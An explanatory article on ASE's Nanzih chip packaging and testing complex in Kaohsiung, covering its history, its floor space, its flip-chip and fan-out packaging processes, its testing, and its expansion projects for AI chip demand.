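# ASE's Nanzih complex in Kaohsiung: chip packaging and testing concentrated on one site

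## What is the Nanzih complex, and how did it become so large?

The Nanzih complex is the headquarters and main factory site of Advanced Semiconductor Engineering (ASE), a Taiwanese company that packages and tests chips for other firms. It is in the Nanzih district of Kaohsiung, a port city in southern Taiwan, in an industrial park that began as an export processing zone. ASE started there in 1984 with one factory. At the end of 2023 it had 23 plants in the park, most of them identified by a number such as K12. News reports and company filings often give figures for "Kaohsiung", which also include ASE's plants elsewhere in the city.

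### Where packaging and testing come in

Chipmaking begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory builds many copies of the same circuit. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, or bare chips, each containing one copy. The dies still have to be mounted, connected and checked for errors before they become working processors (AMD, 2025).

ASE Technology Holding's *Form 20-F*, the 2025 annual report of ASE's parent company (ASEH), divides chip manufacturing into stages. In wafer fabrication, a foundry (a company such as TSMC that makes wafers to other firms' designs) prints and etches the circuits. In the next stage, wafer probe, a tester makes electrical contact with every die, or individual chip, while the wafer is still whole. The operator marks the dies that fail, to avoid the expense of packaging them.

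Packaging, also called assembly, turns each working die into a part that can be mounted on a circuit board. The packager fixes the die to a base, connects the two electrically and covers the die. In most advanced chips the base is a substrate, a small layered circuit board that links the die to the main one. The package protects the silicon and lets heat escape. In final test, specialised machines check whether the finished part works, how fast it is, how much power it draws and how long it is likely to last. ASEH takes part in every stage except circuit design and wafer fabrication.

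Chip companies used to do all of this in their own factories. Many are now "fabless", meaning they design and sell chips but own no factories. They pay a foundry for the wafers and an OSAT (an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company) for the rest. Firms with factories also outsource work. ASE is an OSAT and generally does not own the dies it works on. Customers supply them on consignment, so the cost of the silicon, typically the most expensive component, usually appears in neither ASE's costs nor its revenue. ASE does pay for its machinery, which costs the same whether it is running or idle. ASEH reports that the cost of each unit generally falls as its plants fill up, which is one reason for an OSAT to be big. Across all its sites, ASEH had revenue of NT$308.3 billion (US$9.8 billion) from packaging and NT$71.9 billion (US$2.3 billion) from testing in 2025.

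### ASE, its old rival and their parent

ASE's shares were once publicly traded, but investors now buy shares in its parent company, ASEH. ASEH wholly owns both ASE and Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), another large OSAT, whose main plants are in central Taiwan. It also controls USI, which assembles electronic products and is not strictly a packaging company. The group had more than 95,000 employees in December 2024, according to ASE Technology Holding's *營運模式* ("Operating model").

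ASE and SPIL registered as companies within eight weeks of each other in 1984 and competed for three decades. ASE made its first offer for SPIL shares in August 2015, at NT$45 each. A second offer, at NT$55, lapsed in March 2016 because Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission had not approved it in time. The companies then agreed on a share exchange, and ASEH became the owner of both on 30 April 2018. ASE's shareholders received shares in the new parent, and SPIL's received cash. That month, Wang reported in the *Taipei Times* that the two would keep operating independently under their existing managers.

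None of SPIL's main plants is in Nanzih. ASEH's head office is in Nanzih at 26 Chin 3rd Road, the same address as ASE's Kaohsiung factory. A statement about "ASE" from a Nanzih address may therefore concern the nearby factories or the whole group, and readers can tell which only from the context.

### A duty-free zone on state land

An export processing zone is an enclosed area that customs officers treat roughly as if it were outside the country. Firms inside it can bring in materials and machines without paying import duty, provided they export what they make. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs launched its zones in 1966 and eventually had ten, covering 530 hectares, according to the Taipei Times (2021). A page on a photography site, 360Cities' *Nanzih Export Processing Zone*, dates the Nanzih zone to 1971 and gives its area as 97.81 hectares. The zones' director-general put its founding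 slightly earlier, more than fifty years before 2020.

The duty exemption suited a packager unusually well. In 1984, three years before TSMC was founded, much of the silicon had to come from abroad, and most of the value in a packaged chip was in a die that belonged to a foreign customer. Without the exemption, ASE could have had to pay duty on goods it did not own and was about to send back. Packaging is still an export business for ASE, and customers headquartered outside Taiwan accounted for 82% of ASEH's sales in 2025. It is harder to judge how much the zone's customs status is worth to ASE today, because many of the wafers now come from elsewhere in Taiwan and a 1996 international agreement removed most tariffs on semiconductors.

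In March 2021 officials unveiled a plaque at Nanzih, and all the export processing zones became "technology industrial parks". Older documents call the Nanzih site the Nantze Export Processing Zone, or NEPZ, using an older spelling of the district. Under the law that governs the parks, the Ministry of Economic Affairs may admit research, trading, warehousing and transport businesses as well as manufacturers and assemblers. The old zone administration, which was the parks' landlord, merged with another industrial-parks office to form the Bureau of Industrial Parks, according to a release on Publicnow.

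ASE owns many of its buildings in Kaohsiung but leases the land under them. ASEH's leases from the Bureau in Nanzih expire on various dates, the last in July 2069, which is later than at any other site the group leases in Taiwan. Its science-park leases in Taichung and Hsinchu run out by the end of 2043. ASEH may not sublet or lend the Nanzih land, and the ministry may adjust the rent if the government revalues the land.

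### From one factory to two zones

The brothers Jason and Richard Chang founded ASE in March 1984 and began packaging chips in Kaohsiung the same month. The company added testing in 1990 by buying ASE Test, according to ASE's *Milestones*. A customer could then send wafers to one place and get back chips that were ready to sell. ASEH still describes its Kaohsiung operation as ASE's primary packaging facility and ASE Test Taiwan's primary testing facilities, working with each other and with the foundries.

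In 1997 ASE formalised its link to the foundries through an alliance with TSMC. ASEH still lists that alliance among its competitive strengths. A year later ASE developed its own flip-chip capability. In flip-chip packaging, the packager mounts the die face down on metal bumps instead of running wires from its edge. ASE began producing these packages in volume in 2000, and in 2001 it added a facility for putting the bumps on 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced foundries use. *Milestones* does not identify the plant where the flip-chip work took place, but of the packaging factories ASEH has today, ASE had only those in Kaohsiung and in Penang, Malaysia, in 1998. ASEH now lists flip chip and wafer bumping among its main activities in Kaohsiung.

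ASE also expanded beyond Kaohsiung in these years. In 1999 it bought Motorola's factories at Chungli in northern Taiwan and Paju in South Korea, and by 2003 it had become the largest OSAT. In 2006 a sister company, ASE Electronics, opened facilities in Kaohsiung to make substrates, so the park then held part of the materials supply as well as packaging and testing.

ASE next added floor space. In May 2010 it announced that it had broken ground on K12, an eleven-storey building of 70,200 square metres for flip chip and for packages with copper wiring (ASE, 2010). It expected to hire 6,000 people. It had also just bought a building from its neighbour WUS, a circuit-board maker, and renamed it K15. At a ceremony in October 2011, ASE marked the completion of K12 and started work in a second-phase zone, where it planned three buildings totalling 122,644 square metres for production and a central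 research laboratory (ASE, 2011).

ASE added more buildings in the second phase. K24, which has 66,120 square metres of space according to ASE (2016), was for research and production in newer kinds of package: fan-out, which spreads a die's connections over a wider area, and system-in-package, which puts several chips into one module. Ho and Shen report in *ASE breaks ground for new factory in southern Taiwan* that ASE broke ground on K25 on 3 April 2018. According to Wang, K25 was to cost NT$12.5 billion, mainly for system-in-package work, and to bring in NT$10 billion a year at full capacity. Customers had booked all of K24's capacity before it went into production.

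The complex has grown partly because ASE prefers to build next to its existing plants. At the K25 ceremony, Jason Chang said that ASE was "still scouting for new land in areas adjacent to existing plants". When packaging and test plants are side by side, chips don't have to travel between sites, and a new building can use the staff and services already there. Those services include water recycling. In October 2015, two years after a wastewater incident at its K7 plant, ASE opened a recycling plant that serves its factories in the zone.

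Land inside the older zone was scarce by this time, so the last big project of the period required redevelopment. In August 2020 ASE broke ground on K13, a building with two floors below ground and twelve above (ASE, 2020). The company put NT$8 billion into construction and planned to spend another NT$18 billion on equipment and capacity. The Taipei Times (2020) reported the total as NT$26 billion. At the time, ASE intended K13 for advanced 5G packaging, and the building was one of six factories it planned to build in Taiwan within five years.

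K13 seems to have later become K18. ASE's *Sustainability Report Kaohsiung 2022* lists K13 among the plants due in 2023 and 2024, but ASE's *Kaohsiung Sustainability Report 2023* lists K18 in its place, due in 2024. According to *ASE acquires new plant to expand advanced packaging capacity* (2024), from the trade outlet SemiMedia, K18 "was originally the K13 plant", built jointly with the developer Hung Ching, in which ASEH holds a stake. In August 2024, ASE agreed to buy the plant for NT$5.26 billion, to use it for wafer bumping and flip chip.

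K13 and K18 appear to be the same building, although two details conflict with this. ASE's 2020 announcement mentions them as separate projects, and it gives K13 an area of "over 32,000 square meters", whereas SemiMedia gives K18 109,089 square metres. The difference in area is probably a unit error. Taiwanese builders measure floor space in *ping*, of about 3.3 square metres, and 109,089 square metres is just under 33,000 ping, so the two areas agree if the 2020 figure was really in ping. The separate mention of K18 remains unexplained, though ASE may have reused the number.

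ASE has also forecast fewer jobs relative to floor area at its newer plants. It forecast about 85 jobs per thousand square metres for K12, but only about 27 for K24 and, if K13 and K18 are the same plant, 26 for K18. The comparison is rough because the forecasts were made at ceremonies and K24 includes laboratories. Still, the drop fits with ASE's move to automation. In 2015, the company began planning "lights-out" factories, which can run with few people on the floor.

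### How big is it?

At the end of 2023 ASE had 17 plants in the first Nanzih zone, six in the second, and one, K27, in the neighbouring district of Dashe. Floor space is a better measure of size than the number of buildings, since an eleven-storey block and a small workshop each count as one building. ASEH's annual report for 2025 gives the approximate floor space of its principal facilities in operation at the end of January 2026. The figures below leave out the plants that assemble electronic products, since that is a different job.

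| ASEH's packaging, testing and materials plants | Floor space (million sq ft) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| ASE Inc., Kaohsiung (mainly packaging) | 10.795 | 29.6% |
| ASE Test Taiwan, Kaohsiung (testing) | 1.306 | 3.6% |
| ASE Electronics, Kaohsiung (substrates and similar materials) | 0.612 | 1.7% |
| **All Kaohsiung** | **12.713** | **34.9%** |
| ASE Inc., Chung Li | 4.187 | 11.5% |
| SPIL, four areas of Taiwan | 11.429 | 31.4% |
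| SPIL, Suzhou (China) | 2.171 | 6.0% |
| ASE's other plants abroad | 5.917 | 16.2% |
| **Total** | **36.417** | **100%** |

Kaohsiung has about 35% of the group's space for packaging, testing and materials, or about 56% if SPIL is excluded. This space covers about 1.18 million square metres. A large part of the complex is fairly new. K12, K18, K24 and the first three buildings of the second phase total 368,000 square metres, nearly a third of the space, based on the areas announced for each building and excluding K25.

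Floor space is only a rough guide to output, because old wire-bonding lines and advanced packaging earn very different sums per square metre, and some of the space in the table may be half empty. The table also covers the whole city. DIGITIMES's *ASE leads US$3.4B advanced testing push in Renwu, Kaohsiung* (2026) puts ASE's core base in Nanzih at about 280,000 square metres, against more than 110,000 for newer sites in Luzhu and Dashe and about 50,000 in Renwu, where building had just begun. DIGITIMES does not specify whether these are land or floor areas, but it must mean land, because the six buildings just mentioned already have more floor space than its Nanzih figure. ASE would then occupy a little over a quarter of the Nanzih zone, if the zone's 97.81 hectares include both phases.

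As a rough estimate, if floor space were divided among the Nanzih, Luzhu and Dashe sites in proportion to their land, Nanzih would have about 25% of ASEH's total instead of 35%. The true figure is probably between the two and likely closer to 35%, since all but one of the plants that ASE counted in 2023 were in Nanzih and the newer sites may not yet have filled up.

People who describe ASE as the world's largest in packaging and testing mean the company, not the Nanzih site. AMD calls ASEH the largest OSAT, and Focus Taiwan's *ASE breaks ground on facility in Kaohsiung aimed at meeting AI demand* calls ASE the largest provider of packaging and testing services. In 2010 ASE itself claimed the title for the firm and called Nanzih only its "flagship manufacturing campus". ASE's Kaohsiung report for 2023 describes the Kaohsiung operation as the group's largest site, and the table supports this.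 SPIL has nearly as much space in Taiwan, 11.4 million square feet, but it is spread over Taichung, Changhua, Yunlin and Hsinchu. To match even the low estimate for Nanzih, about 9 million square feet, SPIL would need about four fifths of its Taiwanese space in one of those four places.

ASE is the largest OSAT, but a smaller rival could have put more of its capacity on one site. The most likely candidates are the largest campuses of Amkor, an American OSAT with major factories in South Korea, and JCET, the leading Chinese one. Nobody who calls Kaohsiung the largest site compares it with either on the same measure. Both rivals grew partly by buying companies abroad (J-Devices in Japan for Amkor, STATS ChipPAC in Singapore for JCET), which suggests that their capacity is more scattered. That makes Kaohsiung's lead plausible but doesn't prove it. The evidence supports only the claim that Kaohsiung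 is the largest site of the largest OSAT. A claim about every packaging site in the world would also have to cover the plants where Intel, Samsung and TSMC package chips themselves.

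## How are AI chips packaged and tested there?

An AI accelerator, a processor that trains and runs AI models, usually has several dies in one package. One or more large logic dies do the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them. To give these dies enough connections to each other and to the circuit board, ASE uses layers of wiring, each finer than the one beneath, and joins most of the layers by flip chip.

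### Flip chip, step by step

Packaging starts while the wafer is still whole. One machine deposits a thin metal film over it, and another coats it with a light-sensitive resin and opens a hole wherever a die needs a connection. Electroplating fills the holes with copper and caps the copper with tin-silver solder. Operators then strip off the resin and the exposed film, leaving a wafer covered in copper pillars. The pillars keep their shape when the solder melts, so they can stand closer together than solder balls, which would spread and touch.

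After a saw has cut the wafer into dies, a placement machine turns each die over and sets its pillars on matching pads on the substrate. In a step called reflow, an oven at roughly 250 °C melts the solder caps, which fix the die in place as they cool. A dispenser then runs liquid epoxy, called underfill, along the edge of the die, and capillary action pulls it into the gap. Once hard, the epoxy shares the strain on the bumps. A metal lid goes on top to carry heat away. Lecture slides from IEEE (2022), the engineering society, show one made of nickel-plated copper. Solder balls, added last to the underside of the substrate, will join the package to the circuit board.

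In wire bonding, the older method, the length of the die's edge limits the number of gold or copper wires, whereas bumps can cover the whole face. One square millimetre holds about 44 bumps spaced 150 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) apart, or 625 spaced 40 µm apart. A die 10 millimetres on a side would have about 4,400 bumps at 150 µm spacing, compared with 800 wires if the wires were 50 µm apart around its edge. Doubling the length of the die's sides doubles the number of wires and quadruples the number of bumps.

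Wire bonding still suits chips that need few connections. It brought in 32.9% of ASEH's packaging revenue in 2025, down from 39.8% in 2023, while bumping, flip chip and related work brought in 59.6%. Those shares cover the whole group, including SPIL. The best evidence of bumping and flip-chip work at Nanzih is that ASE agreed to buy K18 for that purpose. The Taipei Times confirms that K18 was formerly numbered K13.

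### Fan-out and the FOCoS family

An ordinary substrate's wiring is too coarse to link a logic die to its memory at full speed. ASE staff wrote in the trade magazine Chip Scale Review (2022) that its copper lines and the gaps between them are each more than 5 µm wide. Fan-out packaging adds a layer of finer wiring between the dies and the substrate. The packager embeds the dies in moulding compound, a hard epoxy, and builds this layer of thin copper wiring, called the redistribution layer, across the combined surface.

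Engineers describe such wiring by the width of the wires and of the gaps between them. Each millimetre of a layer fits 250 wires side by side at 2/2 µm, but only about 42 at 12/12 µm, a figure ASE has used for a conventional substrate.

FOCoS (fan-out chip on substrate) is ASE's family of these packages. In every version, ASE mounts the finished fan-out module on a substrate by flip chip, as if the module were a single die, according to the *FOCoS* page on the company's website. The versions differ in the order of the steps.

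- **Chip-first.** Operators attach the dies to a temporary carrier and mould them into a disc, then build the wiring and bumps on that disc. Yip, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *High-performance computing applications drive reliability of high-density fan-out packaging*, describe this sequence for a package designed by MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company. The dies connect straight to the wiring, with no bumps between. A fault in the wiring can waste good dies, because they are already in place. ASE has mass-produced chip-first FOCoS since 2016.
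- **Chip-last.** The wiring comes first, on a carrier, and the dies go on afterwards with copper micro-bumps. This adds a joining step, but the packager can inspect the wiring before risking any dies on it.
- **Bridge.** A sliver of silicon that contains only wiring sits under the gap between two dies and links them. Operators place the bridges among tall copper pillars on a carrier, mould them in and add a redistribution layer. They then mount the logic and memory dies on top, add underfill and mould again. After removing the carrier they form the lower bumps, cut out the module and mount it on the substrate.

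ASE's chip-first and chip-last test pieces both had 2/2 µm wiring. By November 2022 ASE was offering up to five layers, lines as fine as 1.5/1.5 µm and modules of 34 by 50 millimetres. Problems arise with redistribution layers below about 1 µm or beyond six layers, so ASE developed the bridge. The bridge in its test piece has lines of 0.6/0.6 µm, or about 830 wires per millimetre, while the surrounding layer needs only 10/10 µm. In 2025 ASE added vertical connections through the bridge to shorten the power path. ASE (2025) advertised a threefold cut in power loss.

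*Advanced Fanout Embedded Bridge Packaging Technology for Chiplets Integration* (Cao, 2022) describes two test packages with bridges. The smaller, 40 by 30 millimetres, joined one logic die to one memory stack. The larger, 78 by 70 millimetres, carried two modules side by side, each with a logic die, four memory stacks and four bridges. Both packages passed ASE's reliability tests and stayed within its limits for warping, and ASE (2023) later announced that it had qualified the larger design. Passing these tests shows that a sound package survives, but gives little indication of how many packages come off a production line without defects.

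ASE engineers who give the Nanzih complex as their address report yields for a related design in *Heterogeneous integration structure*. Lee, Chung and colleagues made the fan-out wiring and the substrate separately, glued them together, drilled through the glue with a laser and filled the holes with copper. Their prototype was 67.5 millimetres square and had 2 µm lines. It passed a moisture test and then 1,000 cycles of heating and cooling, and ultrasound scans showed no bubbles or separated layers.

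The reported yield is 71.19%, against 31.42% for a conventional substrate with more layers. The component yields don't quite support the first figure. The fan-out layer yielded 96.98% and the substrate 65.21%, which gives about 63% for the product if both have to work. That is still twice the conventional result, from a first batch of samples.

### Silicon interposers and the two halves of CoWoS

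In 2.5D packaging, the dies sit side by side on a dense wiring layer, most often a silicon interposer, which is a thin slice of silicon with fine wiring on its surface and copper-filled holes through it. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". In the "chip on wafer" stage, the packager joins the dies to interposers that are still part of a wafer, adds underfill and moulding compound, and cuts the wafer into modules. In the "on substrate" stage, it mounts each module on a substrate, which is in effect a very large flip-chip job.

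Yip, Tsai and colleagues give the bump spacings for a MediaTek design in *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package*. Micro-bumps 40 µm apart joined the dies to the interposer, and copper-pillar bumps 150 µm apart joined the interposer to the substrate. Those spacings work out to about 14 times as many connections per square millimetre between the dies and the interposer as between the interposer and the substrate.

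Heat causes a problem at the second joint. For each degree of warming, silicon expands by about 4 parts per million and the substrate by about 15. If the two could move freely, cooling them by 200 °C would shift a point 20 millimetres from the centre by 11 × 10⁻⁶ × 200 × 20 mm, or 0.044 millimetres, relative to the surface below it. The bumps and underfill hold the surfaces together, so the package bends instead.

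MediaTek's package had two interposers on a substrate 85 millimetres square. In one version, each interposer carried a logic die and four memory stacks. The other version had two stacks and two blank pieces of silicon, and its underfill cracked at a corner of the interposer after only 200 temperature cycles. The engineers halved the interposer's thickness to 50 µm and made the bumps taller. The revised package survived 1,000 cycles between −40 and 125 °C, 264 hours at 110 °C and 85% humidity, and 1,000 hours at 150 °C. According to the paper, a TSMC team helped with the simulations. The paper does not mention ASE, so it is evidence of how hard the second half of CoWoS is in general.

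ASE also makes 2.5D packages under its own name. In 2022 it had one in high-volume production, with a logic die and four memory stacks on a silicon interposer and a substrate 70 millimetres square. The ASE staff who described it in Chip Scale Review argued that interposers become too expensive above about twice the size of a reticle, the area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure (roughly 26 by 33 millimetres). They also reported that FOCoS loses less of the signal because its 2/2 µm copper lines are thicker than the interposer's 0.8/0.8 µm lines. Three of the four authors had marketing in their job titles, but ASE sells both products, so it has less reason to disparage either one.

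### What TSMC passes on

A NASA list attributes CoWoS to TSMC, FOCoS to ASE, and two other fan-out processes, FO-MCM and FO-EB, to SPIL. SPIL published its own test results, including 1,000 temperature cycles, in Chip Scale Review (2022). Those results are for SPIL's technology, so they aren't evidence of work at Nanzih.

Trade reports generally describe TSMC as keeping most of the "chip on wafer" half of CoWoS and sending part of the "on substrate" half to ASE and SPIL. This is plausible, because both companies have done work similar to mounting a module on a substrate for decades. Official sources are vaguer. ASE Technology Holding calls itself TSMC's "non-exclusive preferred provider" of packaging and testing, and lists CoWoS among the group's skills without dividing it between ASE and SPIL. *ASE expands globally as Hanmi Semiconductor targets CoWoS packaging demand* (Chiang, 2026) reported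 that ASE was adding capacity for demand linked to TSMC, but named no site.

ASE (2025) plans to use K18B, a Kaohsiung plant due in 2028, for copper-pillar bumping, FOCoS and flip-chip packages "for CoWoS and Chiplets". The "on substrate" half of CoWoS requires bumping and flip chip, so the plan suggests that ASE will do that half in Kaohsiung. It doesn't establish that ASE will join dies to interposers there for TSMC.

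| Work | Whose process | Link to Nanzih |
|---|---|---|
| Bumping and flip chip | Common to the industry | K18 |
| FOCoS and other fan-out | ASE | K24, built for fan-out research and production; a further building planned in the park |
| 2.5D on a silicon interposer | ASE, under its own name | In volume production by 2022, site not given |
| CoWoS, dies to interposer | TSMC | No direct evidence |
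| CoWoS, module to substrate | TSMC | Indirect: plans for K18B, whose number suggests a site beside K18 |
| FO-MCM and FO-EB | SPIL | None |

Another building is a joint project between ASE and the circuit-board maker WUS. It is inside the Nanzih park, and ASE plans to use it for FOCoS and flip-chip packages (ASE, 2026).

### From round wafers to square panels

Fan-out modules can be made on rectangular panels as well as round wafers. The 300-millimetre wafer is round because silicon crystals grow as cylinders, but moulding compound can take any shape. A panel gives more area, and rectangular modules waste less of it. The table below compares the formats using a square module of 5.5 reticles, about 69 millimetres on a side. The counts assume a regular grid and ignore the width of the saw cut. ASE engineers were already discussing larger modules in 2025.

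| Format | Area (mm²) | Modules that fit | Area used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 mm round wafer | 70,700 | 9 | 60% |
| 310 mm square panel | 96,100 | 16 | 79% |
| 600 mm square panel | 360,000 | 64 | 84% |

The smaller panel has 36% more area than the wafer but holds 78% more of these modules. For small modules, the gain would be closer to 36%.

In early 2025 ASE's chief executive, Tien Wu, announced a line in Kaohsiung for 600-millimetre panels, with trial production to follow by the end of that year. In May 2026 ASE announced an automated line for the 310-millimetre format, with production expected to begin in the first half of 2027 (*Driving performance, scalability, and efficiency for next-generation compute workloads*, 2026). This line will make FOCoS with 2/2 µm wiring and the bridge version with 8/8 µm wiring around the bridges. ASE did not give its location, so it could be the Kaohsiung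 line in a smaller format or a separate one. Neither announcement places a panel line in Nanzih specifically.

A smaller panel would make sense, because warping gets worse quickly with size. At a given curvature, the height of the bow rises with the square of the sheet's width, so a sheet 600 millimetres wide bows four times as far as one of 300. A bowed sheet is harder for machines to grip and keep in focus, and each new layer is harder to line up with the last. At a 2026 conference, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, saw severe warping in an Intel test package that was only 240 millimetres square.

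Semiconductor Engineering's *Fine-Line RDL Structure Analysis of Fan-Out Chip-on-Substrate Platform* summarises a simulation of chip-last FOCoS in which warping and stress became significant problems as the number of wiring layers grew. The packager's main remedy is the choice of materials. Cao compared moulding compounds by multiplying their stiffness by their thermal expansion, and found that a moderate product gave flatter modules than a very high or very low one.

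Checking only a module's flatness can miss differences in stress. Wudjud, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Warpage Evaluation in Embedded Bridge Package for Advanced Package Solutions*, simulated a package with different sets of bridges and power components embedded in it. As the embedded parts grew larger and more numerous, the module's warping hardly changed, but the peak stress rose from about 21 to 40 megapascals.

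### Co-packaged optics

Copper wires lose more of a signal over longer distances and at higher data rates, so data centres use optical fibre for longer links. Co-packaged optics moves the conversion between electricity and light into the same package as the processor or network switch, which leaves only a short stretch of copper. In the design ASE staff described in Chip Scale Review, the electronic driver dies sit directly beneath the optical die instead of next to it.

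ASEH offers co-packaged optics for network switches and separate laser units, but describes the technology for the group as a whole. The only factory it lists as making optical engines is in Chengdu, China, and joined the group in January 2026. ASE may well be developing co-packaged optics at Nanzih, where it has research laboratories, but there is no firm evidence that it makes them there in volume.

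### Testing a package with many dies

If a package has twelve dies, each 99% likely to be good, and faults are independent, the chance that all twelve are good is 0.99¹², or about 89%. About one package in nine would fail, and the packager could seldom recover the good dies. If each die were 99.9% likely to be good, the chance would rise to nearly 99%. It is therefore worth testing dies thoroughly at wafer probe, when a bad one can be discarded without losing the others.

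ASEH's testing revenue has shifted toward wafer probe, which rose from 35.4% of the total in 2023 to 44.0% in 2025, while final test fell from 61.5% to 54.0%. These figures cover the whole group, not just Nanzih, and a change in the mix of customers could have caused the same shift.

Chips that pass probing still need testing after packaging, which can damage a die or leave a bad joint. At final test, a handler presses the package into a socket and a tester runs a program written for that chip. ASEH's testers can test packages with more than 30,000 contacts. Some chips also go through burn-in, where they run hot and at raised voltage long enough to make weak parts fail in the factory. Others go on to system-level test, where they operate roughly as they would in a real machine, to catch faults final test missed.

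ASE Technology Holding lists advanced logic and stacked chips among the specialities of ASE Test Taiwan's Kaohsiung plants, but doesn't list Nanzih separately. The company charges for testing mainly by the number of seconds a chip spends on the machine. A chip that takes twice as long to test needs twice as many testers for the same output, and those testers take up floor space.

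## What is being built for AI demand, and how much of it is in Nanzih?

ASEH calls its most advanced packaging and testing, mostly of AI processors, "leading-edge advanced packaging" (LEAP). LEAP revenue rose from US$0.6 billion in 2024 to US$1.6 billion in 2025, or from 6% to 13% of packaging and testing revenue, according to Statementdog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's results call. ASEH first forecast US$3.2 billion for 2026 and by July had raised that to more than US$3.7 billion, according to the transcript of a later call, Statementdog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). It is aiming for at least US$7.5 billion in 2027, according to TrendForce's *ASE Again Raises 2026 CapEx to Record US$10.5B* (2026). These figures cover the whole group, including SPIL, so they indicate the strength of demand but not Nanzih's share of the work.

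Little of ASEH's LEAP revenue comes from packages it handles from start to finish. In early 2026 the main sources were still the "on substrate" half of CoWoS and wafer probe. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that full-process packaging would bring in about US$300 million in 2026, less than a tenth of LEAP revenue.

ASEH spent about US$5.5 billion on buildings and machines in 2025. In February it planned to spend US$7 billion in 2026, then raised the plan to US$8.5 billion in April and US$10.5 billion in July. In October it raised the plan again, to US$11.5 billion, according to the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 (*先進封裝需求強勁！「這大廠」喊Q4營收增8% 目標價上看800元*, 2026). It had spent US$4.1 billion by the end of June, so it would have to spend another US$7.4 billion in the second half to meet the latest plan. At the company's shareholders' meeting in June, Tien Wu said he expected spending to stay high in 2027.

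The existing plants had little room for more work. In the second quarter of 2026 the group's packaging and testing plants ran at 80–85% of capacity on average, but Kenneth Hsiang, ASEH's head of investor relations, said everything except newly installed lines was close to full. Even wire bonding was short of capacity. ASEH's growth rate depended on how fast it could install machines and finish buildings. In late 2025 its Taiwanese plants had already been at or near full capacity while the group average was about 80%, so most of the spare capacity was abroad.

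ASEH's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was NT$244.16 billion, up 44.8% from a year earlier, and about half of it came from packaging, according to EconoTimes' *ASE Technology Q3 Revenue Rises 44.8% as Packaging Accounts for About Half* (2026). Revenue rose 27.8% from the second quarter, but much of that increase probably came from USI's electronics assembly. ASEH had forecast quarterly growth of about 40% in that business, compared with 11–13% in packaging and testing.

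### The projects in Kaohsiung

The table lists ASE's main recent projects in the city. None of them belongs to SPIL.

| Project | Purpose | Announced cost (NT$ billion) | Floor area (m²) | Completion |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| **Nanzih** | | | | |
| K18 | Bumping, flip chip | 5.26 (building only) | 109,089 | Purchase agreed August 2024 |
| K18B | Bumping, FOCoS, flip chip | 17.6 | Unknown | Early 2028 |
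| Park III, two buildings | Logistics; packaging and testing | 17.8 | Unknown | Mid-2028 |
| Joint building with WUS | FOCoS, flip chip | Unknown | Over 113,000 | September 2029 |
| **Elsewhere in Kaohsiung** | | | | |
| K27, Dashe | Packaging and testing | Unknown | Unknown | In place by the end of 2023 |
| K28, Dashe | Testing | Unknown | Unknown | Due in 2026 |
| Renwu, two phases | Wafer and chip testing | Over 108.3 | Unknown | April and October 2027 |
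| Luzhu, two phases | Advanced packaging | About 100 | About 218,500 | Phase 1 open; no date for phase 2 |

The only evidence that K18B is in Nanzih is its number. ASE broke ground on K28 in Dashe in 2024, but it is unclear whether the plant has opened.

K18B and the Park III project are separate, though they cost nearly the same and their completion dates are one quarter apart. ASE broke ground on K18B, a single factory, in October 2025, and on the two Park III buildings in March 2026. One of the Park III buildings will be an automated warehouse that receives, stores and sends out materials, according to ASE (2026). The other will package and test chips for AI and high-performance computing, and also test older types of package and power modules.

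The risk of double counting is greater for the Park III buildings. In November 2025 ASEH's board approved a joint development in Nanzih with Hung Ching, the developer that helped build K18. The development is probably the Park III project under another description, so the table lists it once.

Luzhu is the furthest along of the large new sites. On 13 November 2026 ASE opened the first phase and broke ground on the second. It had bought an existing factory there for NT$6.5 billion and fitted it with production lines, which was quicker than building a new one. ASE Technology Holding expects the two phases to employ about 5,000 people and bring in about NT$80 billion a year when full. Luzhu is ASE's first large advanced packaging plant in a science park, a type of industrial estate run by a different government agency from the Nanzih park.

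The Renwu figures need more caution. According to ASE (2026), the plant is a joint investment with WinWay, a test-socket maker, and Horng Terng, an automation company, so the NT$108.3 billion may include their money. However, Focus Taiwan reported that Tien Wu said ASE itself would invest that sum. ASE projects annual output of NT$177.3 billion at Renwu, about two and a half times what the whole group earned from testing in 2025. Either ASE expects extraordinary growth or the projection includes more than testing fees.

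ASE's jobs figure for K18B is almost certainly wrong. ASE said in 2025 that the factory would create "nearly 20,000 new jobs", about a fifth of the group's workforce. It forecast only 1,470 for the Park III buildings, which cost slightly more. ASE appears to have forecast 26 jobs per thousand square metres for K18. At that density, 20,000 people would need about 770,000 square metres, roughly 65% of all the floor space ASE and its sister companies have in Kaohsiung. An extra zero would explain the discrepancy, since nearly 2,000 jobs would imply a building of about 77,000 square metres, similar in size to K12 or K24.

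### How Hung Ching builds plants for ASE

In a typical joint development in Taiwan, one party contributes the land and a developer pays for construction. They then divide the finished building in agreed proportions. ASE leases its land in Nanzih, so it contributes the use of the site. If ASE wants the whole building, it later buys the developer's share.

The arrangement lets ASE put off part of the construction cost and spend the cash on machines in the meantime. Hung Ching pays for the building but has a likely buyer next door. The drawback is that the two companies are related, so if ASE overpaid, money would pass from ASEH's shareholders to Hung Ching's other owners, and if it underpaid, the reverse would happen.

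The price of K18, about NT$48,000 per square metre, doesn't look high. The total is about a third below the NT$8 billion that ASE announced for constructing K13, which appears to be the same building. ASE may have paid less because it already owned part of the building. If so, adding the 2020 construction budget to the 2024 purchase price would count part of the building twice.

### What the buildings need

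Advanced packaging requires a steady floor, because machines that print wiring 2 µm wide or set dies on micro-bumps 40 µm apart lose accuracy if it shakes. ASE is designing K18B to a standard called VC-B, which limits the speed of floor vibration to 25 µm per second. Each stricter grade halves the permitted speed. At the VC-B limit, a floor vibrating ten times a second moves about 0.4 µm, a fifth of the width of a 2 µm wire. The machines' own mountings absorb some of this movement.

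K18B will also have a separate utility building for the equipment that supplies electricity, cooling water and compressed air. Keeping this equipment together makes it easier to manage. The separate building also keeps vibrating pumps, chillers and compressors away from the production lines, and lets engineers repair or replace them without entering the clean areas.

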